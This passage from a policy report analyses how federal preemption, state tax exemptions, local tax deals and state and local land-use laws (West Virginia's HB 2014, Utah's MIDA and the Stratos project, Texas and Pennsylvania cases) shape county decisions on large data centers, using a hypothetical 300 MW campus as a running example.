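Those who expect preemption argue that the United States could fall behind China in AI if enough counties refuse data centers, and that Congress will therefore treat computing capacity as it treated gas pipelines. President Trump supports data centers and wrote in August 2026 that communities that reject them will end up "backwards and poor." The libertarian magazine Reason notes that national security concerns still win the industry some support in Washington, and that the Telecommunications Act offers a precedent for a larger federal role.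 But Reason predicts that federalism, rather than preemption, will save data centers.

So far, more evidence supports the forecast that Congress will stay out. Senators rejected the 2025 moratorium almost unanimously, even though its effect on zoning was uncertain. The White House has asked Congress to leave zoning alone, and Republicans who voted for the moratorium have campaigned on local control. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) describes restrictions on large data centers as a rare issue with wide support in both parties. *Daily on Energy* (Patteson and Merino, 2026) reports that Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, opposes a national pause on construction. But he has also said he is not sure federal data center legislation is necessary.

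Technology companies have mainly lobbied for broad permitting reform to help energy projects, according to E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers not so much Congress*. A campaign against county zoning would anger local officials whose votes the companies still need.

The case for federal power was also stronger for pipelines than it is for data centers, because one county along the route can stop a whole pipeline, while a data center developer refused by one county can look for another. The national argument for preemption will stay fairly weak as long as enough places with available power approve data centers. If refusals spread, that argument will get stronger, but more members of Congress will also represent voters who wanted their county to refuse. A federal license that replaces the county's vote therefore seems unlikely in the next few years. Requiring local officials to meet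 deadlines and give written reasons, as federal law does for cell towers, seems more plausible because they would still get to vote.

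## State tax breaks and what they do to county decisions

A state tax break lowers the developer's costs, mostly at the state's expense, but the 300 MW project still needs all the same approvals. The county collects property tax on the finished campus, so the five supervisors may have a financial reason to vote yes even if the state loses money on the project. Several states paused or cut these tax breaks in 2026, but most bills to do so failed.

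### How the exemption works

A company normally pays sales tax when it buys servers and a matching "use tax" when it brings them in from another state. An exemption lets a qualifying data center avoid both taxes on servers, and usually on cooling equipment and generators too. Forty states subsidize data centers, most commonly with a sales tax exemption, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). Warner and Thornton (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, note that Texas also exempts electricity, which most states do not.

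The exemption is worth more to data centers than to most industries because they spend so much on equipment and replace it so often. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's auditor, reports that equipment made up 68 percent of data center investment in Virginia and construction only 20 percent. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study of Georgia's exemption, found that operators typically replace equipment every three to five years.

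If an operator buys $1 billion of servers in a state with a 6 percent sales tax, the exemption saves it $60 million. If it replaces them every five years at the same price, it would buy four sets over 20 years and save $240 million. A factory with $1 billion of machines that lasted 20 years would save $60 million once. If the 300 MW campus held $6 billion of servers, it would save $360 million on the first set.

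The National Taxpayers Union (2026), which campaigns for lower taxes, denies that these exemptions are subsidies, because states almost always exempt business equipment. The usual reason for exempting it is that businesses pass the tax on in their prices, and customers may then pay sales tax again. But many states exempt only large data centers, so a small company pays tax on the same servers. That looks more like an incentive than a general rule.

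### Investment and job thresholds

For a tax break, states usually require a minimum investment and a minimum number of jobs. To qualify in Texas, a data center of more than 100,000 square feet must invest $200 million over five years and create 20 jobs that pay at least 120 percent of the area's median salary. A larger one can get a longer exemption if it invests $500 million, creates 40 such jobs and reserves 20 MW of transmission capacity. Illinois requires $250 million over 60 months and 20 jobs, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026).

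Georgia sets lower thresholds for its tax break in less populated counties to attract data centers to rural areas. A project must be worth $250 million and provide 25 jobs to qualify in a county with more than 50,000 people, but $25 million and five jobs are enough in a county with fewer than 30,000. Florida, by contrast, limited its exemption in 2025 to data centers with at least 100 MW of computing load.

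The 300 MW campus would easily meet the investment thresholds in Texas, Illinois and Georgia. JLARC reports that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. If each of the campus's six buildings employed 50 people, the exemption on the first set of servers would cost $1.2 million per permanent job. Construction would employ many more people, but only temporarily.

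Texas exempts companies' purchases from tax immediately but gives the companies five years to meet the exemption's requirements. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by July 2026 the state had audited only 20 of 138 qualified data centers and found that six had violated the requirements. Those six must repay the tax.

### What the exemptions cost

| State | Latest annual cost | What the figure covers |
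|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $1.94 billion, fiscal 2025 | State and local sales tax, as reported by operators |
| Texas | At least $1.3 billion, fiscal 2026 | State sales tax, from a 2025 forecast |
| Georgia | $474 million, fiscal 2025 | State sales tax, estimated by researchers |

The cost of Virginia's data center sales tax exemption rose by half in a year, from $1.29 billion, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) gives a lower figure of $1.6 billion, which probably leaves out local sales tax. JLARC found that five companies received 82 percent of the benefit, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a critic of the exemption.

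When Texas created its tax exemption for data centers in 2013, analysts predicted "no significant fiscal impact." The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year until 2022. In 2025, the state forecast that it would cost $3.2 billion over two years, but that figure is already out of date because officials expect to certify about 10 more data centers each month.

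The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) compares the $474 million that Georgia gave up through its data center tax exemption with the about $42 million in state tax from the activity the exemption attracted. Ohio's exemption cost more than $1.5 billion in 2025, over 10 times the original estimate, according to The Daily Signal's *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech*.

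### Local tax breaks

Counties and cities can offer their own incentives. A property tax abatement reduces the bill on land, buildings or equipment for a set number of years. Under a payment in lieu of taxes, the company pays a negotiated amount instead of the normal bill. A local development authority that owes no property tax can also lower the company's taxes by issuing bonds, taking title to the campus and leasing it back to the company. The company may buy the bonds itself, since its aim is to save tax rather than borrow money. Some Virginia localities have instead cut their tax rate on computer equipment.

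These deals usually leave the county with substantial revenue. In metro Atlanta, a typical campus worth just over $2 billion would owe $33.6 million a year in local property tax, and local governments would waive $5.9 million of that, or 18 percent. Fulton County's development authority gave a $1.8 billion Microsoft project a $75 million break and still expects local governments to collect $198 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?* (2026). Microsoft announced in January 2026 that it would stop seeking local tax breaks.

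A county also collects less tax if it undervalues a campus. Fulton County values one QTS campus at about $223 million, though the company has called it a multibillion-dollar investment. The county's chief appraiser says its commercial assessments meet state standards.

### Who gains and who loses

In Virginia, the state bears most of the cost of the data center tax exemption, while localities get most of the tax revenue from the data centers. The state taxation department estimates that data center investment from fiscal 2024 and 2025 will generate $1.7 billion in state tax and $3.6 billion in local tax over five years. The exemption on that investment cost $3.2 billion. For fiscal 2025 alone, the state would collect about $1 billion over five years after giving up roughly $1.6 billion, a loss even if the exemption had attracted every data center in the program.

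Loudoun County, Virginia, collected $733 million from data centers, or 31 percent of its revenue, according to JLARC. MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy, reports that the county has cut its residential property tax rate by nearly 40 percent in eight years. Still, Loudoun's supervisors ended by-right zoning for data centers in March 2025.

Suppose the 300 MW campus's land, buildings and servers were worth $8 billion. At the rate implied by Atlanta's typical campus, it would owe local governments about $130 million in its first full year, which may be more than a rural county's entire budget. The amount would fall as the servers lost value. The supervisors do not have to replace the $360 million in sales tax the state gave up, so they can reasonably see the project as a good deal for their own residents. West Virginia weakens this incentive by sending most data center tax revenue to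 the state instead of localities.

Most Kentucky counties levy a 3 percent utility tax for schools, so school districts can benefit from a data center's electricity use. A tax lawyer quoted in *States diverge on data center tax incentives* (Leddy, 2026) said a 650 MW campus could more than double funding per student in one of the state's smallest districts. Officials in Louisville and Lexington, where the school districts do not levy the tax, have called for a pause on data centers. The lack of this tax revenue may be one reason, though large cities also have other uses for their land.

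### Secrecy and competition between counties

Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before revealing a project's details. Suppose the developer of the 300 MW campus is considering two counties. Each county would collect $130 million in the first year if it won the campus without an abatement and nothing if it lost, so both have a reason to offer a discount. If officials cannot discuss the project, neither county can easily check whether the other has made an offer. The developer can use a rival bid, or the possibility of one, to ask for a larger discount. Residents may learn the terms too late to influence them.

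States also compete for data centers with tax breaks. In 2009, North Carolina quickly passed one worth an estimated $300 million over three decades after Apple showed more interest in putting a data center in Virginia. Apple chose North Carolina, and Virginia then created its own exemption. Raul Martynek, who runs the developer DataBank, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that if a state rejects incentives and stops building power plants, "we'll go somewhere else."

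A county with a good site gains bargaining power as the utility's work advances. The developer could lose its place in the grid queue by moving, so its threat to leave becomes less credible. The county may get better terms by negotiating late, or by refusing to discuss an abatement until the utility has reported its timetable.

Little direct evidence shows how much nondisclosure agreements cost counties. State secrecy also makes deals hard to compare. Texas's comptroller refused to release the value of individual companies' exemptions, citing state law, and Virginia law bars the state from publishing figures that identify a company. Fourteen states do not disclose even the total cost of their data center tax breaks, according to a study covered in News From The States' *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

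Minnesota lawmakers proposed in 2026 to ban nondisclosure agreements for subsidized projects. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, wants to stop state and local agencies from signing them for any data center, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (2026). A ban would let counties compare offers, but they could still undercut each other.

### Attempts to repeal the exemptions

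Lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict data center tax breaks. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities found that eight states passed one, and only Maine repealed all its data center subsidies. Maine's law applies to data centers that begin operating on or after August 1, 2026.

In Virginia, the Senate wanted to end the exemption in 2027, eight years early, while the House wanted to extend it with new conditions. The dispute held up the state budget until June. Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026) reports that under the compromise, data centers kept the exemption but must pay a new tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. At full load, the 300 MW campus would owe about $29 million a year. Over five years, the tax would recover about 40 percent of the $360 million the campus saved on its first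 servers.

Other states stopped admitting new projects. Arizona froze its exemption for three years, until June 2029, although Governor Katie Hobbs had wanted to abolish it, according to MultiState (2026). The governors of Ohio, Illinois and Massachusetts paused their programs without a new law. Those pauses are easier to reverse, and companies that already have an exemption can generally keep it.

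Pennsylvania's House voted in June to revoke the state's tax exemption for data centers, with support from both parties, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026). Both chambers passed repeal language that month, but it had not reached the governor by September, according to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026). Kentucky created its exemption in 2024 and expanded it in 2025.

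Texas could make the largest change in 2027. Governor Greg Abbott has listed repealing the exemption as a priority, and Senator Joan Huffman, who chairs the finance committee, has promised a bill to reform or repeal it. Warner and Thornton expect lawmakers to consider taxing existing projects too. Taxing them would affect companies that chose Texas partly because they expected 10 or more years of tax-free equipment.

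### How far tax breaks change where companies build

JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies using Virginia's exemption would not have come to the state without it. Georgia adopted that figure for a 2022 study. Justice and Shepherd then built a statistical model from national data, accounting for electricity prices, wages and fixed differences between places, and attributed only 30 percent of Georgia's data center activity to its exemption.

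The Georgia estimate rests on better data than the assumption it replaced, but it is still uncertain. The researchers had to estimate data center employment partly from building size. The true share could also differ between the two states, or have fallen since 2019 as data centers clustered near existing workers and suppliers. A 2018 study by the W.E. Upjohn Institute, an employment research group, supports a low figure, estimating that 75 to 98 percent of companies in all industries would have made the same choice without incentives.

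Virginia's taxation department assumes that the exemption attracted 90 percent of the data center investment, and argues that the state and its localities would have lost about $1.3 billion in net revenue without it. With Georgia's figure of 30 percent, the same calculation implies that they would have gained about $3.9 billion without the exemption. Under this method, the exemption pays for itself only if it attracts at least 75 percent of the investment.

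Companies usually consider incentives last, after narrowing their choices by disaster risk, infrastructure and above all electricity, according to Justice and Shepherd. A tax break can therefore decide between two final sites, but it doesn't make a site attractive if no power is available. JLARC found that data center companies consider costs over 15 to 20 years, so uncertainty about future taxes may also deter them.

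### Withdrawing a tax break or refusing a rezoning

At a single site, refusing a rezoning does more to stop a project than withdrawing the tax exemption. The developer of the 300 MW campus cannot build without the supervisors' vote, but it can build without the exemption if it pays $360 million more, or 4.5 percent of the campus's $8 billion cost. A repeal could raise costs by about 7 percent on some projects, according to *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026). A developer with a good grid connection might pay the extra cost rather than start again elsewhere.

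A state could prevent more construction by withdrawing the exemption than any one county can. If Georgia's estimate is right, repeal might reduce data center activity there by about 30 percent, including on land where zoning allows data centers by right. A state can also tax replacement servers at existing campuses, while a county cannot remove those campuses by refusing a rezoning. But repeal would leave the county's property tax in place, so supervisors who wanted the revenue would still have a reason to approve the remaining projects.

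If one state repealed its exemption, data center construction would fall less nationally than in that state, because some of the lost projects would move to states that kept theirs. If every state repealed at once, developers could not avoid the tax by moving within the country. Each campus would then cost perhaps 5 to 7 percent more, but companies that already accept long waits and high prices for power would probably still build most of the campuses they had planned.

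## State laws that limit county and city control over siting

Tax breaks leave a county's vote on a data center in place, but other state laws can remove it. West Virginia has removed it for large data centers. Utah can place a site under a state authority with its own land-use rules. Texas never gave most of its counties zoning power, and Pennsylvania lawmakers have considered deadlines for local decisions. Local government's role in approving the 300 MW project would therefore differ among these states.

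| State | Local vote on the 300 MW project | State role |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | None | Certifies the campus within 14 days |
| Utah, in a state project area | One vote, on whether to include the site | A state authority sets the land-use rules |
| Texas, outside a city | Usually none | No state zoning either |
| Pennsylvania | Rezoning and permit | Bills would have set deadlines and limited special rules |
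| Florida and Virginia | Rezoning and permit | Leaves the decision to local officials |

### West Virginia's ban on local regulation

West Virginia's House Bill 2014 first passed the House of Delegates 88 to 12 on April 1, 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The Senate approved it 32 to 1 near the end of the session, WVOW Radio reported. In the West Virginia Legislature's *§5B-2-21a. Data Centers*, lawmakers justified the bill by citing competition with China and arguing that the concentration of data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, was an easy target for cyberattacks and spies. They also advertised West Virginia's "least restrictive regulatory environment in the Nation."

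The law covers data centers that reserve at least 90 MW for servers and the equipment that supports them. Several buildings with the same owner can count together toward that threshold. If cooling took 40 percent of the 300 MW campus's power, 180 MW would remain for the servers, twice the threshold. The developer would notify the state, and the commerce secretary would have 14 days to certify the campus. The definition depends on a data center's size, ownership, use and opening date, but not on whether the site is suitable.

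The West Virginia Legislature's *§5B-2-21b. Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects* bars counties and cities from enforcing any rule that would "limit, in any way" the construction or operation of a campus the state has certified. The ban covers zoning, noise and lighting rules, building permits and inspections. The campus must still follow the state building code and pay local taxes and service fees. The State of West Virginia's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025), a one-page summary for developers, offers a state official's help in finding a site and securing power and water.

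The same exemptions apply to certified microgrid districts, where a local power network can supply a data center. A county therefore cannot allow the server buildings and then use zoning to refuse the gas turbines. The 300 MW project would no longer need the rezoning, the special use permit or county building permits, but it would still need water, power, and state and federal permits.

### Where West Virginia's tax revenue goes

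West Virginia also changed who benefits from a data center. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §11-6N*, the state divides the regular property tax on the value that a large data center adds to a site:

- 50 percent goes toward cutting the state income tax;
- 30 percent goes to the county where the data center stands;
- 10 percent is for all counties, in proportion to population; and
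- 10 percent is for state economic development and grid funds.

Allen, Bastress and O'Leary (2025), in *Five Ways HB 2014 Harms Communities, Local Governments, and Schools*, calculated how the law would change local tax revenue from a $2 billion data center in rural Tucker County. The county commission would receive about $4.7 million a year instead of $6.2 million, and the schools would receive nothing instead of $9.3 million. State school aid would make up much of the schools' loss, but they would still have about $1.9 million less than under the old law, or $1,914 per pupil. If the 300 MW campus were worth $8 billion and taxed at the same rates, about $19 million a year would stay in the county instead of $62 million.

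Voters can recover some of this revenue by approving "excess levies," extra property taxes from which the state takes no money. Tucker County's schools could therefore benefit from a data center if residents passed such a levy. The law also bans payments in lieu of taxes for these projects, so counties can no longer use such deals to outbid each other, though they have little reason to bid when they cannot refuse a project.

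Allen and colleagues argue that the tax provisions violate the state constitution, which limits the state's own property tax to 1 cent per $100 of value. They say the state exceeds that limit when it takes money that counties and school boards have levied. The state could answer that it has not raised anyone's tax rate, but its position is harder to defend because the constitution also requires the legislature to divide property tax revenue among local bodies in proportion to their levies. Even if a court struck down the tax provisions, it could leave the ban on local zoning in force.

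### Attempts to restore local control in West Virginia

Senate President Randy Smith told Tucker County residents in November 2025 that he wanted to restore more local control, according to Mountain State Spotlight (2025). Two bills in 2026 would have done that. Senator Garcia introduced the West Virginia Legislature's *Senate Bill 658* (2026) in January, and a House bill from February, listed in BillTrack50's *WV HB5620* (2026), did not leave committee. Late in the session, neither chamber had taken substantive action on local control, according to Country Roads News' *Data Center Legal Fight Continues as Opposition Group Files Appeal*. MultiState reported that Governor Patrick Morrisey did not want to reopen the law.

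West Virginia's House of Delegates voted 87 to 6 against an amendment that would have let residents block a data center, according to Coyne (2026) in *WV House passes new data center development rules without local control*. The county would have had to hold a special election on the project if 10 percent of the people living within 10 miles signed a petition. Delegates then approved rules that require developers to disclose any unreasonable burden on neighbors and explain how they would offset it. More than 930 residents had commented on an earlier draft of the rules, many of them worried about water or the loss of local control.

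At a meeting after the 2026 session, House members again agreed to keep regulation at the state level (West Virginia Legislature, *House Panel Discusses Data Center Regulation*, 2026). In August, Morrisey and legislative leaders announced seven principles for data centers, including protections for water and electricity customers (News and Sentinel, *WV leaders pledge ratepayer and water protections in new data center principles*, 2026). The governor also promoted the income tax cuts that data centers would help fund (Aton, *West Virginia seeks to blunt data center opposition with new plan*, 2026).

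Governor Morrisey's data center plan promises to work with communities, but parts of it have no legal force. Rick Handley, president of the Mason County Commission, does not oppose data centers, and one is already under construction in his county. But Johnson (2026), in *Morrisey’s data center plan promises communities a voice in the process*, quotes him as saying that companies "can put as many as they want to."

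Neighboring Putnam County adopted a resolution in September after Google announced a data center there. The resolution calls on developers to pay their full utility costs, protect water and limit light and noise (Johnson, 2026, *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*). HB 2014 bars counties from regulating certified data centers by ordinance or resolution, so Putnam County can ask Google to meet these standards but probably cannot enforce them.

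Opponents have had to turn to state permits. In Tucker County, they challenged the air permit for a data center and gas plant proposed by the company Fundamental Data. An appeals court dismissed the challenges in August on procedural grounds. Coyne (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups to ask State Supreme court to decide jurisdiction* that the groups planned to ask the state's highest court which court should hear the case.

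### Stratos and Utah's development authority

Utah's Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA) can take over land-use decisions at particular sites, although the state has not banned local regulation of data centers. The legislature created MIDA in 2007 to develop underused military land. The governor appoints five of its seven voting board members and legislative leaders appoint the other two, according to *5 things to know about MIDA* (Knox and Cabrera, 2026). Under the Utah Legislature's *Authority Creation and Powers*, land in a MIDA project area is exempt from county zoning and other local ordinances. If another law requires a local government's consent to something in the area, MIDA gives that consent instead.

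The Stratos project began as a plan for a data center campus and gas power plant on about 40,000 acres of private land in Box Elder County. Its developer is O'Leary Digital, co-founded by the television investor Kevin O'Leary. State officials brought in MIDA because the Air Force wanted sites with their own electricity and computing power, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area* from the Utah Governor's Office. MIDA's board approved the project area on April 24, 2026.

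The county still had one important vote because MIDA could not include nonmilitary land without the consent of the county and the landowners, according to KSL's *Utah, Box Elder County officials mull plan to spur energy production*. The commissioners consented on May 4. The governor's office expected the project to bring the county $30 million a year at first and $108 million when complete.

Commissioner Lee Perry later said the county had limited ability to block the project because much of its land had no zoning. If the commissioners had refused, the developer might have tried to build on the same land without MIDA. Utah Citizens' Counsel's *Power, Water, and Preemption* reports that the commissioners wanted a "seat at the table." But they may have had more leverage than Perry suggests. MIDA can issue bonds and levy taxes to pay for infrastructure, so losing its help could have made the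 project harder to finance.

### Why Stratos shrank

Public opposition reduced the size of the site after the county gave up most of its control. Utah Senate President Stuart Adams, who chaired MIDA's board and was running for reelection, publicly demanded that O'Leary cut the project to about 10,000 acres. O'Leary refused, then agreed to 20,000 acres, according to Utah News Dispatch's *O'Leary Agrees to Cut Stratos Data Center Area in Half* (2026). Adams said the "effective size" had fallen by 75 percent because the developer would also set land aside for farming, wildlife and open space.

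Halving O'Leary's site does not necessarily reduce its computing capacity. In October the project's backers still said its power plants could eventually reach 9 GW, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. On 20,000 acres, that would be 0.45 MW per acre, well below the 0.75 MW per acre of the 300 MW project, so the smaller site could still hold all the planned power. A cap on power would constrain the project more directly, and the developer has accepted one of 1.5 GW for the first phase after feedback from Governor Spencer Cox.

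Perry and another commissioner lost their Republican primaries in June, partly because of the data center controversy. Adams also lost his seat. By August, Cox was calling the approval process "not good" and asking for a bigger role for his office, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Box Elder data center process was ‘not good,’ Gov. Cox says* (2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz went further, saying MIDA should not decide on new data centers at all, KSL's *A 'huge mistake'* reports.

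Stratos is still going ahead. It needs state air and water permits, and three lawsuits were pending in October. In one, a political advocacy group and five residents argue that the Utah Constitution does not allow an unelected body to hold MIDA's powers, according to Alliance for Better Utah's *Better Utah Takes Legal Action Against MIDA*.

On December 2, Box Elder County's commissioners zoned the county's unzoned land and banned new data centers from unincorporated areas if they need at least 10 MW of power or 10 acre-feet of water a year. Stratos, which might use 1,000 acre-feet a year, is exempt, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*.

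The new ordinances also strengthen the county's position if MIDA proposes another project area. In May, a developer that failed to get the county's consent could have turned to unzoned land, but the next one would be left with land where the county has banned its project. The commissioners could still set the ban aside by consenting to a new project area, so whether it holds will depend on whom residents elect.

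### Texas counties and the San Marcos ban

Most Texas counties have no zoning power. They can regulate some matters, such as how a developer divides land or builds in a floodplain, but they generally cannot prohibit a data center on farmland. The state's large-load law, Senate Bill 6, applies to the grid connection and does not give counties that power.

Hill County commissioners still voted 3 to 2 in May 2026 for a one-year moratorium on new projects, which led to threats of legal action. *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (Arauz Peña, 2026) reports that challenges from developers have made it hard for communities in the area even to slow data centers down.

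The developers seem to have the better legal argument. Hill County would need to find a state law that lets it halt construction. It could say the pause protects water supplies or public safety, but a court would probably want a more specific grant of power. Even a moratorium that a court later overturned could use up half of the 300 MW developer's two-year land option. But the county would have to pay for the lawsuit, and a small county may give in before a judge rules.

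Texas cities do have zoning power. In June, San Marcos, between Austin and San Antonio, used it to make data centers an ineligible use citywide because of fears about water and energy. *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge* (Hallas, 2026) reports that State Senator Paul Bettencourt has promised a challenge. San Marcos has a stronger case than Hill County because a statute lets it decide how land is used.

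A Texas city's zoning applies only within the city limits. A developer could build just outside San Marcos without a rezoning, though it might still need something else from the city, such as water. In its 2027 session, the legislature could give counties some control over data centers in those areas, or it could override San Marcos's ban.

### Pennsylvania's proposed deadlines

Pennsylvania's bills would have left more of the decision with local officials. Walko and Skovdal's *Uniformity vs. Authority* describes four of them as they stood in February 2026.

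The original version of Senate Bill 939 applied to data centers of 50 MW or more. It would have barred towns from imposing stricter limits on them than on other industrial buildings in the same district. For example, a town that allowed 60-foot warehouses could not have limited data centers to 50 feet. Towns would have had 30 days to decide on an ordinary use permit and 120 days on a conditional one. If a town missed a deadline, the developer would have received approval automatically.

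That bill would have helped the 300 MW developer much more on industrial land than on a farm. A town would have had to treat a data center like other industrial buildings in the district. As Walko and Skovdal describe it, though, the bill would not have required anyone to rezone farmland, so the supervisors could still have voted no. The automatic approval would have mattered most in small towns, where part-time officials might struggle to review a large application in 120 days.

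Senate Bill 991 would have required the state to choose at least 15 sites, such as closed power plants, and take over the review of construction plans there. Developers would still have needed proof of zoning approval. House Bill 502 would have let a state board override local zoning for power plants of 25 MW or more, including those built for data centers. A town that could still vote on the server buildings might therefore have had no vote on the gas turbines beside them. House Bill 2151, the mildest of the four, called for a model ordinance that towns could adopt or ignore.

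By July, lawmakers had removed the zoning limits from Pennsylvania's Senate Bill 939, and the bill had still not come up for a full vote, according to the American Planning Association. The state's two-year legislative session ended on November 30, so supporters of any bill that had not passed must start again in 2027.

Developers already have some protection because Pennsylvania courts strike down outright bans. Walko and Skovdal warn that if a town adopts a ban and a developer defeats it in court, the developer might be able to build anywhere in the municipality. They advise towns to write strong noise, height and setback rules for all industry now. Those rules would survive even a law that required equal treatment.

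### States that left the decision to local officials

Florida, by contrast, expressly protects local zoning authority over data centers under Senate Bill 484, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed in 2026. The law makes it harder for a developer to argue that a broader state law overrides local zoning, although a later legislature could repeal this protection.

Virginia has mostly declined to intervene. Its legislative auditor found "not currently a compelling reason for a state role" in local data center approvals, MultiState reports. The auditor suggested giving localities explicit authority to require noise studies. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill on site assessments in 2025, but Virginia now requires them for facilities of 100 MW or more. The assessments give supervisors more information and leave them free to refuse a project. However, Loudoun County tells residents that it cannot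 adopt a total moratorium because state law requires it to consider each application on its merits.

Georgia's Department of Community Affairs reviews large projects and asks data center developers to estimate their water and electricity needs. A local government cannot approve a project until the review is finished, but the department cannot itself approve or reject the project.

### Housing, renewable energy and drilling

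States override local zoning for other kinds of development much more often. The American Planning Association compared state limits in July 2026:

| Local zoning rule or land use | States that limit local control |
|---|---|
| Accessory dwelling units, such as backyard cottages | 18 |
| Zoning for single-family homes only | 8 |
| Zoning that excludes homes from commercial or industrial areas | 11 |
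| Large renewable energy projects | 27 |
| Data centers | 1 |

The Regulatory Review refers to "several states" with laws limiting local regulation of data centers but names only West Virginia. It may be counting laws that speed up permits or restrict the grounds for refusing them, while the planners counted only limits on zoning.

Of the 27 states that limit local control over renewable energy, 21 take zoning authority away from localities when a project exceeds a certain power capacity. Some of these laws are decades old and had little effect on wind and solar farms until the farms grew large enough. Six states have more recently set limits on how strict or how lenient local wind or solar rules can be. California, Florida, Oregon and Washington let developers choose between local and state approval. The state process often takes longer, but experienced developers may find it more predictable.

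In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing, which uses high-pressure fluid to release oil and gas from rock. In May 2015, Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 40, which took most control over drilling away from cities and left them limited authority over matters such as noise and traffic. Denton repealed its ban the next month. If Texas treated data centers the same way, the San Marcos ban might not last past the 2027 legislative session.

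In other states, attempts to override local control of drilling have failed or not lasted. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2012 that required towns to allow drilling in every zoning district, but the state's supreme court struck down that requirement in 2013. Opponents could use the decision against a law that forced data centers into residential areas, though a deadline or an equal-treatment rule would be easier to defend. Colorado's supreme court struck down two cities' restrictions on hydraulic fracturing in 2016, but the legislature gave local governments more power over drilling in 2019.

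### Whether states will override more refusals

Reason argues that state preemption has worked for housing but is unlikely to work for data centers. Neighbors often oppose new apartments, while state lawmakers tend to want growth, so housing advocates have moved decisions to the state. Governors and legislators increasingly side with neighbors who oppose data centers.

Housing preemption has been less successful than this comparison suggests. Only eight states limit single-family zoning, and only California and Vermont have come close to ending it. But the claim about data centers fits most of what happened in 2026. Pennsylvania lawmakers dropped their zoning limits, Florida protected local authority, and Utah's leaders turned against the process that had approved Stratos. New York's governor imposed a statewide pause.

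Local opposition does not always stop preemption. West Virginia is the clearest example. Its House rejected the petition amendment by a huge margin, despite hundreds of comments from residents. States have also overridden local opposition to large wind and solar farms, partly because they could not meet their clean energy goals if too many counties refused.

State lawmakers may have less reason to override local control for data centers than for housing. New housing can bring traffic to one neighborhood while lowering rents across a region, which gives lawmakers a reason to overrule the neighborhood. With a data center, the host county often collects most of the new tax revenue, while households elsewhere may help pay for the grid upgrades, so a legislator from another county has little to gain by overriding a refusal. West Virginia gave legislators from other counties a reason to limit local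 zoning by using half of the new property tax revenue to cut the state income tax. Other states could do the same, and New Hampshire lawmakers considered a similar limit on zoning in 2026.

Data centers also differ from oil and gas projects because developers can often build them elsewhere in the same state, whereas a city's drilling ban can leave a valuable deposit in the ground. State leaders who want the investment can therefore let one county refuse a data center, as long as others with available power accept.

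More laws as broad as West Virginia's therefore seem unlikely in the next few years. Deadlines and equal-treatment rules have a better chance of passing, because lawmakers can support them while saying local officials still decide. States may also override local control through laws written for other purposes. Utah created MIDA to help military bases, and Pennsylvania's power plant bill would have covered gas turbines at a data center without limiting a town's vote on the data center itself.

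## Local refusals, bans and votes, and how they fare in court

Where a state leaves the decision on a data center to local officials, they can attach conditions to an approval, refuse a rezoning, end by-right approval, pause applications, ban data centers or let voters decide. A ban restricts developers much more than a condition does, but it is not always more likely to survive a court challenge.

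### Conditions

The US Supreme Court limits the conditions that a county may attach to an approval. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), an Oregon city would let a store owner expand only if she gave up land for flood control and a bike path. The Court ruled that such a demand must relate to the project's effects and be roughly proportional to them. In 2013 it applied the same test to demands for money. The county could therefore make the developer of the 300 MW project repair roads that its trucks damage, but it would struggle to defend a demand for a new high school.

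A developer in a hurry may agree to more than a court would require. Saline Township, Michigan, opposed Related Digital's $7 billion data center, which will serve Oracle and OpenAI. It refused the rezoning, and the developer sued. The township then negotiated a deal in October 2025 in which Related Digital promised $4 million for farmland preservation, $2 million for a community fund and $8 million for area fire services, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. The $14 million is about 0.2 percent of the project's cost.

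### Refusing a rezoning

Virginia courts uphold a board's refusal to rezone if reasonable people could disagree about it. In July 2026, supervisors in Prince William County, Virginia, unanimously refused to amend the county's comprehensive plan for Dulles South, a proposed data center campus of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). The comprehensive plan guides later rezonings.

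A developer that loses such a vote can wait for a friendlier board or look for another site. In some states it can also claim exclusionary zoning, meaning the locality has unreasonably shut out a lawful use of land. Related Digital made that claim in Saline Township and reached a settlement within five weeks.

### Exclusionary zoning in Michigan and Pennsylvania

Saline Township's board voted 4 to 1 in September 2025 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland. The developer's affiliate and the landowners sued two days later, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. In Michigan, a local government may not totally exclude a lawful land use if it has suitable land and there is a "demonstrated need" for that use, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Sun Times News reported that a lawyer for the township told residents the need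 could come from the surrounding area, perhaps all of Washtenaw County.

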